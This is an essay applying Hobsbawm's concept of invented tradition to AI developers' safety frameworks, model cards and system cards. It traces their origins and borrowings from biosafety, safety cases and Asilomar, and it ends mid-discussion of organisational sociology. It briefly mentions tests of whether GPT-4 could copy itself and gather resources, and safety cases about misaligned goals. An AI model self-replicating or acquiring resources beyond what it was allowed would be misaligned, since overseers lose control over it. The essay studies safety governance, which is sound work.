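# Have AI developers' safety frameworks and model cards become invented traditions?

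## What an invented tradition is, and which safety practices are in question

An invented tradition is a fairly recent practice that seems to continue something older and that people repeat by rule, mainly for what it symbolises. *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, collects studies of such practices, including the ceremonies of the British monarchy, the Highland tradition of Scotland and the display of authority in Victorian India. Scholars have used the idea since, though later historians have disputed parts of it.

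The companies that build the most capable AI models have acquired a set of safety practices, and these are recent too. A developer that releases a major model usually publishes a long report on what the model can do and what risks it carries. Many developers also have a standing policy on how they will test for severe dangers and what they will do about them. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, dates the first policy of this kind to September 2023. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and it introduced the concept.)

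All of these practices began with a technical purpose, but how well they still serve it is less clear. Companies may now keep them up mostly for legitimacy, meaning the belief of outsiders or staff that a company's conduct is proper and its authority deserved. On that view, the practices have become ceremony. A rival view is that they are working tools, which developers revise as people revise any tool. Displaying the practices publicly may also constrain a company, because a promise made in public is harder to break.

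No published study seems to have applied Hobsbawm's concept to AI developers, so its application here is an inference from his text. The closest work, *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), analyses how the language of leading generative-AI companies' public safety documents establishes authority, responsibility and legitimacy.

### Hobsbawm's definition

In the book's introduction, Hobsbawm defines an invented tradition as a set of practices, "normally governed by overtly or tacitly accepted rules", with a ritual or symbolic character. The practices are meant to instil values and norms of behaviour through repetition, which itself suggests continuity with the past. Where they can, the people who keep up the practices also link them to a suitable period of history.

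Hobsbawm counts a tradition as invented if someone deliberately created it, or if it took shape without a single author within a short, dateable period. Britain's royal Christmas broadcast, which began in 1932, is an example of the first kind, and the habits around the football Cup Final are an example of the second. AI developers' safety practices could therefore be invented traditions even though nobody designed them as rituals.

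His opening example is royal pageantry, which looks ancient but in its modern form dates from the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Not all Victorians thought Britain was good at it. In *The Context, Performance and Meaning of Ritual*, a chapter of the same book, Cannadine quotes Lord Robert Cecil, who watched Queen Victoria open parliament around 1860 and decided that a talent for ceremonial belonged mostly to people from southern climates. The ceremonies improved later, and Lall (2022), in *How and why Britain's greatest inventions of royal ritual and pageantry came about*, quotes Cannadine's dates for the heyday of invention, from 1877, when Victoria became Empress of India, to 1914. Edward VII revived the state opening of parliament as a full-dress occasion with a coach procession. His lying-in-state at Westminster Hall was an innovation that later royal funerals copied. By then,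 in Cannadine's words, the British had persuaded themselves that "they were good at ceremonial because they always had been".

The parliament building is a clearer example because the choice of style is on record. In 1835 a royal commission had to settle the style of the new Palace of Westminster. Neo-classical architecture was popular, but according to UK Parliament's *Rebuilding the Palace*, people associated it with revolution and republicanism, while Gothic seemed to embody conservative values. The commissioners therefore insisted on Gothic or Elizabethan. They also decided against keeping the old palace's layout, so the new building had a medieval look but a new plan.

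Hobsbawm calls this kind of continuity "largely factitious", meaning manufactured. The plainer word "fictitious" also works, as long as it describes only the link between the old materials and the new practice. The materials themselves can be genuine, like the surviving Westminster Hall, which the new palace incorporated.

The past that a tradition refers to doesn't have to be long, either. After the Second World War, parliament deliberately rebuilt the Commons chamber on the same basic plan, although MPs had first sat in the original only in 1852. Revolutionary movements reject the past but have their own, which may start at a date like 1789. Some traditions refer to no outside history and, as Hobsbawm puts it, establish their own past by "quasi-obligatory repetition". After a few repetitions, people come to treat omitting the practice as a lapse, and the earlier repetitions serve as its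 past. This matters for AI companies because a practice only three years old can qualify.

### Custom, routine and tradition

Hobsbawm distinguishes tradition, which is invariant, from custom, which can change. When a village claimed common land by custom from time immemorial, the claim often reflected its current strength against the local lord. Workers might call a right the custom of the trade even if they had won it quite recently. Precedent limits change in such cases but also legitimizes it. In Hobsbawm's example of a law court, custom is the substance of what judges do, and tradition is the wig, robe and ritual that surround it. The parallel in an AI company would be the difference between what staff actually do to decide whether a model is safe and the form of the document that reports the decision.

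He also distinguishes tradition from convention or routine. He calls this distinction the less important one, but for safety practices it is probably the more important. Any repeated job produces routines because they are efficient; an aircraft pilot's work is full of them. A technical routine is justified by what it accomplishes, and people readily change or drop it when their needs change. A horse rider's hard hat is technical, like a soldier's steel helmet, but wearing a particular kind of hard hat with hunting pink (the red coat of English fox-hunters) is a tradition. The test is whether people would accept a more effective substitute. Armies are rather conservative, yet they will adopt a differently shaped helmet if someone shows that it protects better, while fox-hunters would not change their costume for that reason.

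A routine can become outdated without becoming a tradition. Hobsbawm acknowledges that any practice gathers inertia and that people can grow attached to it. He also points out that routines work best as habit or reflex, which makes it harder to respond to unforeseen events. An AI developer that keeps running an outdated test may therefore just have a bad routine. To be a tradition in his sense, the test would also need some symbolic significance, which can't be inferred from its being outdated.

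Still, he thinks the two are inversely related. A tradition is weakening when people defend it on practical grounds, as when liberal Jews explain the ban on pork as ancient hygiene. Conversely, objects and practices become fully available for ritual use once practical use no longer constrains them. The spurs on a cavalry officer's dress uniform matter more to tradition when there are no horses. The umbrellas that Guards officers carry in civilian dress lose their significance unless they are tightly furled, and therefore useless. Lawyers' wigs could hardly have gained their present meaning until other people stopped wearing wigs.

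This remark is the most suggestive part of the introduction for thinking about AI. If developers keep publishing a safety report after models have outgrown its tests, the report begins to resemble the spurs. But Hobsbawm only suggests the idea, with a handful of examples and no explanation of the mechanism. His remark is a reason to check whether safety reports follow the same pattern, but it doesn't show that they do.

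### What such traditions do

Hobsbawm sorts the invented traditions of the industrial age into three overlapping types. Some express a group's cohesion or membership in it, some establish or legitimise institutions, status and authority, and some serve socialisation by teaching beliefs and conventions of behaviour. He tentatively suggests that the first type was the most common and that the other functions largely flowed from it. For AI safety documents, legitimation is the obvious candidate, since regulators, customers and journalists all read them. The documents may also express group membership, since a company that publishes the same kinds of document as the leading developers shows that it belongs among them.

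He observed that older traditional practices were specific and strongly binding, while invented ones promoted vaguely defined values ("patriotism", "loyalty", "playing the game") through virtually compulsory symbolic acts, such as standing up for the national anthem or the flag ritual in American schools. The signs of belonging to a group mattered more than its rules. If AI safety practices have gone the same way, we should expect to find loose talk of "safe" or "responsible" development alongside a firm expectation that developers will publish safety documents. A policy that names the test result at which a company will hold a model back would be evidence against this, because it is much closer to a specific rule than to a sign of belonging.

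### Five questions to put to a practice

The concept of invented tradition does not explain why an organisation would keep a practice after the reason for it has gone, and the AI case needs that explanation. Hobsbawm grants that invented traditions are not all equally permanent, but says that his main concern is how they appear and establish themselves, not their "chances of survival". He does remark that ceremony in the armed forces and the law shows no real sign of weakening. In a later chapter, *Mass-Producing Traditions*, he observes that conscious invention succeeded mainly where the public was ready for it. The German Empire had 327 monuments to Emperor William I by 1902 and still could not make him a popularly accepted founding father. That observation concerns whether a tradition becomes established. A theory of why organisations keep practices that have lost their reason has to come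 from elsewhere, chiefly from sociologists who study ceremony in organisations.

With that gap in view, the concept comes down to five questions:

1. Do people repeat the practice by rule?
2. Do they invoke a past, if only the practice's own?
3. Is the continuity with that past fictitious?
4. Is the use of the practice symbolic rather than technical?
5. Does the form survive the loss of its job?

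The question about survival comes from Hobsbawm's remark about spurs and wigs, not from his definition. A practice can be an invented tradition without having outlived a technical function. The royal Christmas broadcast, for example, had no earlier technical function to lose. The list includes the question because critics of AI safety documents most want it answered.

The judge's wig, Hobsbawm's own example, shows how the questions work and where they give untidy answers.

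Rules certainly govern the wearing of wigs in court. Judges in England and Wales wear them in criminal courts but stopped wearing them in civil and family cases on 1 October 2008, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Modern Court dress*. The rule has been stricter for barristers, the advocates who appear before them. Dan Stacey, a barrister writing in *Counsel* magazine, describes a Mr Bodkin who asked for bail for his client in 1844 without wearing his wig and gown. The judge refused to see or hear him, but granted bail after Bodkin left and came back wearing them. The Bar Council's *Court dress guidance* (2009), last reviewed in July 2025, still lists the hearings at which barristers must wear a wig, though it now allows exemptions on grounds that include religion, race and disability.

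The Judiciary of England and Wales' *History of Court Dress* also presents the wig as part of a costume that evolved over seven centuries. That is fair for the robes, whose pattern was more or less settled under Edward III (1327–77), but the wig was added much later. Until the seventeenth century, lawyers were supposed to come to court with short, clean hair. Wigs became generally fashionable under Charles II, but judges resisted them. Portraits from the early 1680s still show judges in their own hair, and the whole bench seems to have adopted wigs only by 1685.

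The continuity is only partly fictitious. Judges have worn wigs since 1685, but the wig came to signify the legal profession only later. The first judge to wear one looked like any other gentleman. ICLR's *Court dress in England and Wales* dates the wig's use purely as a mark of the profession to the eighteenth century. Stacey, who calls the tradition "largely invented", says it became the barrister's distinct uniform closer to the 1820s.

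As Lord Chief Justice, Lord Burnett defended the wig on both symbolic and practical grounds. In *Keep wigs to help disguise judges, Lord Chief Justice argues*, McKinney reports him as saying that wigs lend dignity and solemnity, and also that they make judges hard to recognise. He had once sentenced a man and then sat opposite him on the Tube home, and the man didn't recognise him. Disguise is a technical function, and perhaps a real one, but it is not why judges adopted the wig. The substitution test also counts against this explanation, because a court that only wanted to hide faces could try other means and no one would mind which. Practical explanations of old forms also need checking. The flap of cloth at the left shoulder of a barrister's gown is popularly supposed to be a relic of a pocket for fees, but according to ICLR it is what remains of the hood on a gown worn in mourning for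 Charles II.

The wig survived the loss of its original purpose, which was to make its wearer look properly dressed. Wigs went out of fashion under George III, and by the end of the eighteenth century the wearers were mainly bishops, coachmen and lawyers. The bishops got permission to stop in the 1830s, but the lawyers continued. In the hot summer of 1868 one judge let barristers take their wigs off, and an eminent advocate said in court that he hoped this "obsolete institution" was coming to an end. In 1948 a House of Commons committee voted overwhelmingly to reject a proposal to ban wigs.

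Yet the civil courts dropped the wig through an administrative decision. The Judicial Communications Office's *Lord Chief Justice announces reforms to court working dress* (2007) put the cost of new gowns at about £200,000 and the savings at around £300,000 a year. A form can outlive its purpose by two centuries and then end because someone with authority consults widely and issues a direction. No one could have predicted from Hobsbawm's definition that the criminal courts would keep the wig and the civil courts would not.

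### The safety practices in question

A model card is a short structured document that states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is the longer report that a developer publishes with a major model, covering its capabilities, the risk tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. Meta's document for Llama 4 is a model card and OpenAI's for GPT-4o is a system card, but companies use the two names inconsistently, so a document's length and contents are a better guide to its type than its title.

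A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR calls these documents frontier safety policies. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR counted twelve, including ones from Meta, Cohere, Naver and G42, when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026, according to Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*.

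A framework works mainly through thresholds and tests. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as enough knowledge of biology to give an untrained person real help in making a weapon. Developers measure a model against these thresholds with dangerous-capability tests, which check whether the model could give serious help with severely harmful acts, such as breaking into a computer network, or carry them out itself.

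Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, describes how a concern about a capability passes through thresholds, tests, the design of safeguards, internal review and what he calls selective disclosure before it appears in a model card, a system card or a risk report. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer states how much risk its models pose and why it thinks so. Outsiders mostly see these published documents rather than the earlier stages. The five questions may therefore have different answers at different stages. A test could be a sound technical routine while the card that reports it has become a formality, or a carefully written card could rest on a test that no longer measures much.

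## What the practices were made to do, and which older fields they borrowed from

We can say that a practice has outlived its purpose only if we know what that purpose was. AI developers' safety practices are all less than ten years old, and the people who started them mostly wrote down what they wanted the practices to do. They often also named the older fields they drew on, so we can check how much they borrowed from each.

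### Model cards

The model card is the oldest of these practices. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because commercial AI systems for uses such as face detection made more errors on some groups of people than on others, and buyers couldn't see this from the documentation, if there was any. The errors came to light only after release, when people ran into them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial software failed to detect her own face, and she and her collaborators later demonstrated disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

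The card was to be a one- or two-page record in which the developer would state the model's intended uses and the uses to avoid, and report error rates separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. The combinations matter because averages can hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a 1976 lawsuit over General Motors' treatment of Black women. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men.

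Their two worked examples show what a reader could learn from a card. The first describes a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and it tended to miss smiles in men as a whole. So it might suit an app that picks out happy moments from a photo album, but perhaps not one for a diverse audience, and further training on pictures of older men might help. The card also rules out using the classifier to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only what the faces looked like. The second example compares versions 1 and 5 of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on terms like "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had noticed, and the developers had made the results more even by version 5. Mitchell and colleagues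 suggest that a card at each launch might have exposed the problem earlier.

A model card works if someone acts differently because of it, for example if a buyer decides against using the model for a certain purpose or a developer retrains it. Outsiders will rarely see that happen, but they can more easily check whether the card breaks down its error rates and names any use the developer advises against. Mitchell and colleagues didn't expect much more than this. They wrote that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of its creator, doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards, and also suggested outside audits. They assumed that someone would weigh the model's benefits against its risks before issuing a card, so they never intended the card to serve as the release decision.

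### Staged release and system cards

OpenAI's first well-known safety practice governed how it released a model. In February 2019 it declined to release GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonation and spam. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and offered a smaller model instead. According to MIT Technology Review, the smaller model was 8% of the size of the full one, and OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May. By then OpenAI had a fuller rationale, which was that releasing one size at a time would let people assess the models, discuss the consequences and evaluate the effects of each stage. Its later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*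 (2019), adds that findings from the smaller models would inform decisions about the larger ones. It also lists imitators, including researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, who released their GROVER model in increments.

A staged release works as a check only if something learned at one stage could change the next. OpenAI roughly accepted that condition in August 2019. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, it planned to release the full model within a few months, but allowed that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan. The full model came out nine months after the first version. That outcome doesn't show whether the check worked and found nothing alarming, or whether OpenAI would have kept to its schedule regardless.

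OpenAI acknowledged from the start that the practice had another weakness, because other people could build such models too. By May it was citing this as a factor in deciding what to release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that some people still recommended staged release, but also that it can easily fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run the model). The weights leaked 12 days later.

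The system card's origin is less straightforward, because Meta was using the term in February 2022 for something quite different from today's reports. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed an overview of how the parts of an AI system interact and what data they use. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented the idea as a way to help everyday users who found rankings and recommendations hard to understand.

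Later that year OpenAI published a document on the risks and limitations of its image generator, DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to it under the file name "system-card", and Fakier, in *System Cards Go Hard*, thinks it was possibly the first system card. According to the document's opening words, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*, it summarizes initial findings on potential risks and OpenAI's measures against them. A press article in the same database also quotes OpenAI's admission of a concern beyond misuse, that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in related technologies.

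With GPT-4, in March 2023, the system card became a long document. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *GPT-4* put it at 60 pages. The stated aims of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* were to set out the model's dangers, describe what the company had done about them and encourage further work on measuring safety. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022, eventually more than 50 of them, in fields from chemistry to law, and they probed and attacked early versions of the model. It also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. (The conclusion was that it probably couldn't yet.)

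Readers could tell that such a card was doing its job if it described a danger that testers found and the developer reduced before release, in enough detail for an outsider to see the difference. OpenAI made some of this possible by comparing an early version of GPT-4 with the one it launched, although it said that it had cherry-picked the examples and that its safeguards were brittle in some cases. OpenAI did not name in advance any test result that would have stopped it from releasing GPT-4.

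### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks set that pass mark, at least on paper. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The policy covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

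Anthropic applied if-then logic by sorting models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which pairs a degree of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as one that only plays chess, and Anthropic put its own model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic would then need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model, and it could not release the model until experts had tried hard, and failed, to get seriously dangerous help out of it.

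A dangerous ability can appear in the middle of training, so Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. It planned to set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin before the real danger level. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If the test had not been too cautious, training would stay paused until the next level's containment measures were in place. A year later Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques.

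Anthropic also distinguished substance from procedure, saying that meeting the higher levels might require showing that testers cannot get catastrophic behaviour out of a model, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming" (attacks by friendly testers). Substance therefore shows in decisions that would otherwise have gone differently, such as a postponed launch or expensive safeguards that the company finished early because a threshold was near. A long period without a pause proves little, because the promise is not tested while models stay below the thresholds.

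The same policy listed publishing a model card among the required measures for ASL-2, as an example of current best practice. In less than five years, the card had become an item on another practice's checklist, and a company could now publish one to comply. This is one way a practice can lose its purpose, though being on a checklist doesn't make something a ritual, as pilots' checklists show.

Other developers adopted a similar structure. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, and graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that remained critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024, with "critical capability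 levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. DeepMind designed it to give early warning and hoped to have it fully implemented by early 2025. The sign that OpenAI's framework is working would be published scores that match what the company then did with each model. DeepMind's framework serves its purpose if a warning arrives early enough for the company to prepare a response.

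At the AI Seoul Summit, also in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and METR counted four more by December 2025. The signatories undertook to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The simplest sign is whether companies have published frameworks with thresholds in them. Of the twelve frameworks that METR examined, nine have capability thresholds and nine have conditions for halting deployment, but all twelve have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. A quarter of them, then, lack the thresholds on which the if-then logic depends. (Two of those three, from Cohere and NVIDIA, emphasise risks in particular domains rather than catastrophe alone, which may partly explain it.)

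### How much of biosafety came across

Anthropic was the most explicit about borrowing from an older field. It modelled its levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which tell laboratories how to handle dangerous organisms. The standard manual, which US health agencies have published since 1984, sets out four levels, from the lowest for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill to the highest for viruses like Ebola.

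Laboratory staff start with a known organism. They look up what disease it causes, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists, then consider the planned work. Anthropic has to start with an ability that a model may or may not have, and test for it. It wrote in 2023 that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do. In both fields, the next step is to assign a numbered level, and each level requires its own safeguards plus those of the levels below. Anthropic adopted this system almost unchanged, including the convention that the number refers strictly to the safeguards and only loosely to the thing they contain. It also kept the underlying rule that the work must wait until the containment is ready.

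The two systems differ in how much they specify in advance. A laboratory knows what the highest biosafety level requires before it handles Ebola. Anthropic defined only the ASLs it was at or near and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". It explained that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had yet built.

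Anthropic's first policy included less about outside inspection. American biosafety has some, though less than people might suppose. The biosafety manual is only advisory, but federal inspectors visit the laboratories that hold the most dangerous listed organisms, and some cities made their own rules. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how a review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for regular site inspections of genetic research laboratories, beyond what federal guidelines required. Under Anthropic's policy, a member of staff would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to help govern the company. Outside experts helped design and run tests, but the policy gave no outsider a right to inspect.

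Biosafety also has records of what has gone wrong. Around 1950, two American researchers, Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike, began surveying infections caught in laboratories, and by 1976 Pike had collected 3,921 cases. Fewer than a fifth followed from a known accident, so laboratories could conclude that they had to worry about invisible routes, such as airborne droplets, as well as spills and needle pricks. No such record of AI catastrophes existed in 2023, so Anthropic based its thresholds on expert judgement about how a catastrophe might happen, and acknowledged that experts disagreed. It planned to exchange incident reports with other developers, but only as one of the measures for ASL-3.

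### Labels, safety cases and Asilomar

Model cards borrowed more modestly. Mitchell and colleagues took the section on unsuitable uses from warning labels on food and toys, and compared the card to the datasheets that tell engineers how an electronic component performs under different conditions. They also cited car crash tests, which came to include female dummies only after researchers found that women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts, and the US Food and Drug Administration, which in 1998 began to require trial results broken down by age, race and gender. They used these examples to show that AI had nothing comparable, so the borrowing doesn't give model cards a false pedigree. But datasheets and trial results work partly because somebody else has the means to check them. An engineer can measure a component and complain if the datasheet is wrong, and the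 FDA can refuse a drug. A proposal by nine researchers could not provide that kind of outside check for model cards.

OpenAI's phrase for the GPT-2 decision, "responsible disclosure", comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits for a repair before publishing. With GPT-2, there was no equivalent of the maker to tell and no repair to wait for. Nuclear physics offers a closer and less encouraging precedent. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how Leo Szilard urged fellow physicists in 1939 to hold back their results on nuclear fission. Some refused, and he could not force them. When Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission had become scarce, they thought this confirmed their suspicions and pressed their government harder to act.

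Safety cases come from industries where one failure can kill many people, including nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In British nuclear power, the operator's safety case has to satisfy a regulator. In 2023 Anthropic thought it was generally not yet possible to provide affirmative evidence that a model was safe. Its policy later required an "affirmative case" about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend) for any model that crossed a certain threshold of ability in AI research, as Anthropic explained in February 2026. This requirement borrowed the burden of proof from the older industries but not the regulator, since Anthropic was both to write the argument and to decide whether it was good enough.

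A safety case can also go wrong in the industries it came from. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

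Asilomar is a different kind of precedent because people mostly borrow its story. In February 1975 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms. Some of them had already called for a pause in certain experiments. The participants recommended extending the pause and matching laboratory containment to risk, and federal guidelines of June 1976 drew heavily on their proposals. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, held a conference at the same centre and produced the Asilomar AI Principles. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI were among the signatories. The venue has no technical bearing on AI, so choosing it looks very like what Hobsbawm meant by a link to a suitable past.

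Aidinoff and Kaiser show that the Asilomar meeting, which people routinely hail as proof that scientists can govern risky research themselves, was a small part of a much larger process. On the evening that officials announced the federal guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge opened a public hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. A local review board then held open meetings twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban, and the city council adopted its own ordinance in February 1977. Biotechnology companies flourished there afterwards. People who cite Asilomar in support of voluntary rules leave out this public intervention.

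### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has assessed nuclear plants and other critical systems, argues that AI developers have taken her field's vocabulary without its substance. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she objects that they use words like "safety" and "risk" in senses that conflict with the established ones, and often treat safety as a matter of aligning a model with human values. Safety engineers ask what harm a system could do in a defined setting. For a self-driving car, that setting is its "operational design domain", the roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. Khlaaf wants something similar for AI, because without it nobody can list what might go wrong or estimate how likely it is.

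She and Sarah Myers West took the argument further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They write that in fields like nuclear power, engineers have to show that a system meets socially accepted limits on risk. AI companies have replaced the traditional methods and terms with vaguer ones, which Khlaaf and West call "safety revisionism", and have ended up setting their own limits. For airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. Anthropic's first policy also had numbers, such as the 50% success rate on self-replication tasks, but they measured what a model could do rather than how likely anyone was to be harmed.

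Developers can answer that a new field has to borrow from somewhere, and that they have been open about it. Anthropic used the word "loosely" when drawing its analogy with biosafety, explained one way the analogy fails, and called the design of dangerous-capability tests a nascent area of research. A footnote to OpenAI's GPT-4 card says that model cards and earlier system cards inspired it. Developers can also argue on practical grounds that a general-purpose model has no single setting to define, and that waiting for a good record of catastrophes before choosing any thresholds would defeat the purpose. The Nimrod case also shows that using the older fields' full apparatus does not guarantee much.

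This is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty, but Khlaaf's main charge is that the methods are inadequate, and candour doesn't fix that. The practical defence is also incomplete, because Anthropic couldn't help the lack of incident data in 2023 but could have invited an outside inspector. And although the policy includes the word "loosely", people can repeat a label like "ASL-3" without that caveat, and it still sounds like a laboratory standard.

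### The meeting at Lake Como

The borrowing from biology looks a little odd, because AI research has a precedent of its own. In June 1972 ten men, nearly all of them from AI research or the computer industry, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie of Edinburgh University organised it with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and the participants included John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. The meeting's original title referred to the "social responsibility of the machine intelligence worker", but by the time it took place this had become the "social implications" of the research, which left more room to discuss benefits.

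Much of their list of dangers would fit into a system card. It included loss of control over systems too complex to understand, the transfer of decisions from people to machines, aids for "political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition. They also suggested remedies, such as controlling access to large databases, and later that year Michie recommended auditing procedures for computer programs. But the conclusion they all signed called for no action, on the grounds that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell considers this reason disingenuous. The participants were willing to fill in a survey about the next fifty years, and some had funding to protect. A government-backed review was about to direct British money away from Michie's kind of research. Michie tried and failed to arrange a second conference for 1974, 1975 and 1976.

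None of the developers' founding documents seems to cite this meeting. The likelier explanation is that the developers didn't know about it. Powell worked from previously unexplored archives, and she found only one mention of the conference in earlier histories, which wrongly states that McCarthy refused to attend. The omission could also be deliberate, because a group that identified the risks and then postponed acting on them is an unflattering precedent.

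Like the group at Lake Como, Anthropic said it was too early to do some of the work, in its case defining ASL-4. But the later document is better in one respect, because it tied that work to the training of Anthropic's first ASL-3 model, whereas the Lake Como group put theirs off until some unspecified time when machines were more capable.

### What is left of "fictitious"

All of this assumes that one can tell a fictitious continuity from a real one, which some scholars doubt. The anthropologists Richard Handler and Jocelyn Linnekin, in *Tradition, Genuine or Spurious* (1984), argued that people make traditions by selecting from the past and interpreting it in the present, rather than inheriting them as fixed objects. Every tradition therefore mixes continuity with change, including those that seem most authentic. In their evidence from Quebec and Hawaii, picking something out as traditional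 had itself changed what it meant. By this reasoning, biosafety is as much a construction as AI safety is. The argument has some merit, because the biosafety manual also drew on earlier practice, some of it from military laboratories, and its writers chose which lessons to keep.

Terence Ranger, Hobsbawm's co-editor, came to have his own doubts about the word "invention". His chapter in the 1983 book covered customs and tribal identities that formed under colonial rule in Africa. In *The Invention of Tradition Revisited* (1993), he wrote that the word made their formation sound too much like a single, deliberate act by Europeans. Many people, Africans prominent among them, had argued over these customs and reworked them for decades. He came to prefer "imagining", a term from Benedict Anderson's work on nations.

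Ranger's correction fits the system card well. Meta used the term for documents explaining recommendations to ordinary users, OpenAI changed it to mean a report on dangers, and Anthropic followed OpenAI. No one person decided what a system card should be, so looking only for its inventor's intentions would miss most of its history.

Handler and Linnekin's objection is a more serious problem for Hobsbawm's test. The test can't rely on a practice having been assembled recently from older parts if every tradition is made that way. But claims about the past can still be right or wrong, and a borrowed name can still lead people to believe something false about what supports the practice. Model cards are hardly misleading by this narrower standard, since Mitchell and colleagues claimed little more than a format. The name "AI Safety Levels" will mislead anyone who assumes it implies inspectors and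 accident records, though not someone who reads the policy carefully. The fiction is clearest with Asilomar, but AI researchers didn't invent it. The story of scientists governing themselves, which leaves out the city council, was already in circulation.

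## The view that the practices have become ceremony

Sociologists who study organisations have explained why a company would keep a safety practice going after it had stopped working. Hobsbawm left that question open, and a borrowed name doesn't answer it either, though it can make a practice look better supported than it is. The sociologists' explanation is the best foundation for the view that AI developers' safety practices have become ceremony. A ceremonial practice is one that an organisation keeps up mainly because it makes the organisation look proper, whatever it accomplishes.

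### Meyer and Rowan's theory

Meyer and Rowan (1977) noted in *Institutionalized Organizations* that researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything. These findings challenged most theorists' view that modern organisations had so many departments, written policies and procedures because these coordinate complicated work efficiently. If formal structure often fails to control the work, something else has to explain why there is so much of it.

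Their explanation was that society supplies ready-made ideas of what a rational organisation should contain. They called these ideas myths because people take them for granted without checking the results, though a myth in this sense may still be true. A company has a personnel department partly because people expect a proper company to have one. When people began to worry about safety and pollution, organisations added programmes and specialists for those too.

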